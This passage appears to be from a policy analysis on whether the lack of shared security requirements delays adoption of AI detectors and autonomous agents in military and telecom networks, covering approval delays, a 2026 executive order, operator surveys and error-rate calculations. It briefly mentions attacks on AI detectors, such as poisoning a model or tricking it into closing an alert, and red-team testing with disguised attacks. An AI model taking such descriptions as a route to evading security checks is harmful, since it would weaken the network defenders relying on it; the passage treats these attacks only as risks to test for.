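
The military has plenty of requirements but no agreed minimum. Adding AI controls to the existing requirements would probably slow approval, but replacing officials' private expectations with a short public list could speed it up.

AI makes approval harder in two other ways. Assessors may not understand the model and may ask for documents that make no sense for an AI model. Programmes may have to resubmit "significant" changes for review, but nobody has defined "significant" precisely. If a detector retrains every month, the question of whether a change is significant would come up 12 times a year.

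Carroll proposes five remedies:

- publish the critical controls and each authorising official's area of responsibility;
- put approval documents into a standard format that software can read;
- once a system meets the critical controls, test it continuously with automated AI red teams instead of working through the remaining controls as a checklist;
- experiment with AI agents that find and reuse earlier assessments, starting with low-risk unclassified systems;
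- make one approval valid across the military for defined types of system, with a list of exceptions such as nuclear command and control.

The first remedy is close to what supporters of a baseline standard want. The third would help with models that change often, but automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find, as Nasr and colleagues showed with defences for language models. The fifth suits some parts of a review better than others. If one official has checked how a vendor controls access to its model, a second official can reasonably accept the result. A measured miss rate transfers much less well, as the Potsdam replication suggests.

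Congress has also acted on delays. Carroll notes that the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires time limits for approvals, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal.

### Speed and security in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), promises that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Trump had called off signing a nearly identical draft in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to reduce the US lead over China.

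The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, expand programmes for AI-based defensive tools. CISA also had to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations are probably the least able to test a detector themselves, so they would benefit most from a published test result.

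Section 3 of the order concerns the most capable AI models. It requires a classified process to measure their cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. But measuring how well a model can attack or defend computers would not show whether an intruder could poison it or trick it into closing an alert, and the order does not mention either problem.

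The ban on licensing also leaves room for other requirements, such as purchasing rules, which limit what a particular customer may buy rather than whether a developer may release a model at all. Nothing in the order stops DoD from requiring tests of the detectors it buys. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner interprets the order, together with the July suspension of the second phase of CMMC, as an instruction to cut bureaucracy but "keep the security requirement real". The order is a statement of policy, however, and contains no data on whether security requirements have slowed deployment.

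### What operators say is stopping them

Industry surveys mostly point to barriers other than a lack of requirements. Brown (2025) surveyed people at mobile operators for *AIOps Network Operator Survey*. Amdocs and RADCOM, which sell software to operators, paid for the report. Bain & Company's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks* describes a survey conducted with TM Forum. TelecomTV's *Telcos need a revamp to make the most of AI* covers a 2026 EY study, and SecurityBrief UK reports on a survey of telecom executives in six countries. The network company Globalgig asked businesses about AI in their own networks.

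| Survey | Respondents | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 84 people at network operators | Connecting AI to older systems and several vendors' equipment 55%; skills 40%; resistance within the organisation 37%; data 35% |
| Bain & Company | Technology chiefs at operators | Outdated technology, incompatible vendors, moving off old systems, lack of AI talent |
| EY, in TelecomTV | More than 90 telecom executives | Budget 54%; skills 43%; unclear strategy 34% |
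| SecurityBrief UK | 255 telecom executives | Lack of agreement among executives 47.5%; skills; fragmented deployments |
| Globalgig | Businesses | Security, privacy and data quality together 23.8% |

These results count against the claim that missing requirements are the main barrier, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. The six factors Brown reports do not include security requirements, so respondents may not have been able to choose them. In a separate question about the biggest obstacle, 24% chose the accuracy, explainability and trustworthiness of AI models, the most common answer after integration (37%). Respondents who chose that answer might want a security standard, or just a more accurate model.

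Globalgig's respondents come closest to naming security as the main barrier, but their answer combined security with privacy and data quality. Also, 78.5% of them had already deployed "AI-driven networks", a term that could cover anything from an alert filter to an automatic repair system.

Standards might help most with data and compatibility. Computer Weekly's *WBA publishes initial guidance on artificial intelligence and machine learning* summarises a report in which the Wireless Broadband Alliance, a Wi-Fi industry group, identifies data as the main bottleneck and fragmentation as another major barrier. The alliance recommends standardising frameworks, including data models, interfaces and the management of models over their lifetime, rather than algorithms. It mainly wants products to work together, but security testing would also benefit, because a tester can replay the same recorded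 attacks to two detectors only if both can read the records.

A security requirement would do less about false alarms. GSMA Intelligence's *Cybersecurity threats will raise the bar for future AI-Native Networks*, written after an industry event held with Huawei, reports that operators are hesitating because of false positives, false negatives and a lack of explainability. They also worry about feeding private network data into AI models. Sommer and Paxson gave some of the same reasons in 2010 for the limited use of anomaly detectors. A rule that made vendors disclose their error rates would help buyers avoid a bad detector but would not improve it. Adoption might reasonably fall if a disclosed rate was high.

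The cost of requirements could slow adoption or speed it up. In EY's 2025 research, 55% of telecom security chiefs said their budgets were inadequate, and 40% had difficulty balancing security with the speed of innovation. A compulsory third-party assessment would raise a vendor's costs and probably its prices, but it could also save buyers money by replacing part of their own reviews. In the example above, the shared review saves 980 days in total if there are 50 buyers, but nothing if there is only one.

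Operators have continued to adopt AI without waiting for common rules. Terje Jensen of the Norwegian operator Telenor told TelecomTV that companies should keep revising their plans as new information arrives. Telenor asks its suppliers whether they use the most capable AI models to look for vulnerabilities and what they find, and it wants to hear about vulnerabilities before a patch is ready. Other operators may be asking the same suppliers the same questions. A common requirement could reduce this repetition, but the repetition has not stopped Telenor from adopting AI.

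### Advice and power to act

The argument is more convincing for AI that can act on a network than for AI that only advises. *Telcos optimistic about AI revenue potential but urge agentic AI caution* (Le Maistre, 2026) reports in its headline that operators are more cautious about AI that can act. In Brown's survey, 42% to 45% of respondents expected within a year to deploy agents that monitor service quality or recommend repairs, while 33% to 36% expected to deploy agents that carry out changes themselves, or plan and set up networks. The gap is small for a survey of 84 people, where each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

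Brown also reports that 64% of respondents were either unlikely to deploy fully automatic repair or planned to do so in two to three years. This figure seems to cover everyone who did not expect to deploy it within one year, including many who expected to within two, so it is not evidence that two thirds of operators are avoiding such systems.

Some AI already acts without approval. Legg told Reuters that AT&T uses AI to analyse fault reports and, in some cases, repair the faults automatically. T-Mobile's system adjusts antennas when nearby sites fail. The company says it restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour during a storm in January 2026, and to 90% within eight hours. Legg still thought that fully autonomous networks were "years away" because people have to solve the complex problems, and he did not cite missing security requirements as a cause.

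A simple calculation shows why power to act needs more evidence. Let b be the benefit of a correct decision, c the cost of a wrong one and q the probability that a decision is wrong. Using the model is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × b > q × c, so q < b/(b + c).

Suppose a correct suggestion saves an analyst five minutes and a wrong one wastes 15. The model then saves time overall if it is wrong less than 25% of the time, and 11 trials without a mistake would show this with 95% confidence. Suppose instead that the model can disconnect a server by itself, and that a correct decision saves an hour of staff time but a wrong one wastes 10,000 minutes across the company. The error rate then has to be below about 0.6%, which would take about 500 trials without a mistake to show with the same confidence.

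Few buyers could run 500 realistic trials, so a shared test would be far more useful for a model that acts. The trials would also have to include deliberate attacks, because an intruder who finds one reliable trick can cause the damaging mistake at will.

But operators can also reduce the harm from a mistake. If the assistant is allowed to disconnect only one office laptop for an hour, and a mistake wastes 60 minutes, the tolerable error rate rises to 50%. Five trials without a mistake would then be enough. The winning team at a TM Forum competition in October 2026 demonstrated a system that stopped autonomous operations when they crossed preset limits and asked a person to decide. Operators who set such limits can give AI some power to act before anyone agrees on a standard. Missing requirements are therefore most likely to delay systems with broad powers whose mistakes are hard to contain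 or reverse.

### What would test the claim

None of these surveys or papers compares adoption before and after a security requirement took effect. A single before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence anyway, because models improve and prices change in the meantime. A better method compares a group that becomes subject to a requirement with a similar group that does not:

effect = (change in the first group) − (change in the second group).

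For example, suppose the share of organisations that let a monitoring model act alone rises from 10% to 25% in the first group and from 10% to 18% in the second. The estimated effect is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

In December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will make third-party assessment compulsory for most intrusion detection systems sold in the EU. Researchers could then test whether requirements affect adoption by comparing buyers inside and outside the EU. However, many vendors sell the same product in both places, so buyers elsewhere may benefit from the assessment too. The Act also doesn't name attacks on models, so the comparison would test the effect of general security requirements. TM Forum's certification would be a poorer comparison because the operators that volunteered for it are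 probably more advanced than the rest.

DoD could run a cleaner test when it publishes its critical controls, as Carroll recommends. It could randomly divide authorising officials into three groups. One would continue as before, another would publish its existing critical controls, and the third would publish them and require a test with disguised attacks. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of clearer expectations, and comparing the last two would show the effect of an additional requirement. The Air Force has about two dozen of these officials, and groups of eight would reveal only a large difference, so the other services would need to take part.

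DoD would have to start recording approval times now, counting from the vendor's first request, because Carroll found that much of the delay comes before the vendor's paperwork is complete. It should also record which models are allowed to act and how many disguised attacks each one misses. Otherwise, a group that approved detectors faster by checking them less thoroughly would appear successful.
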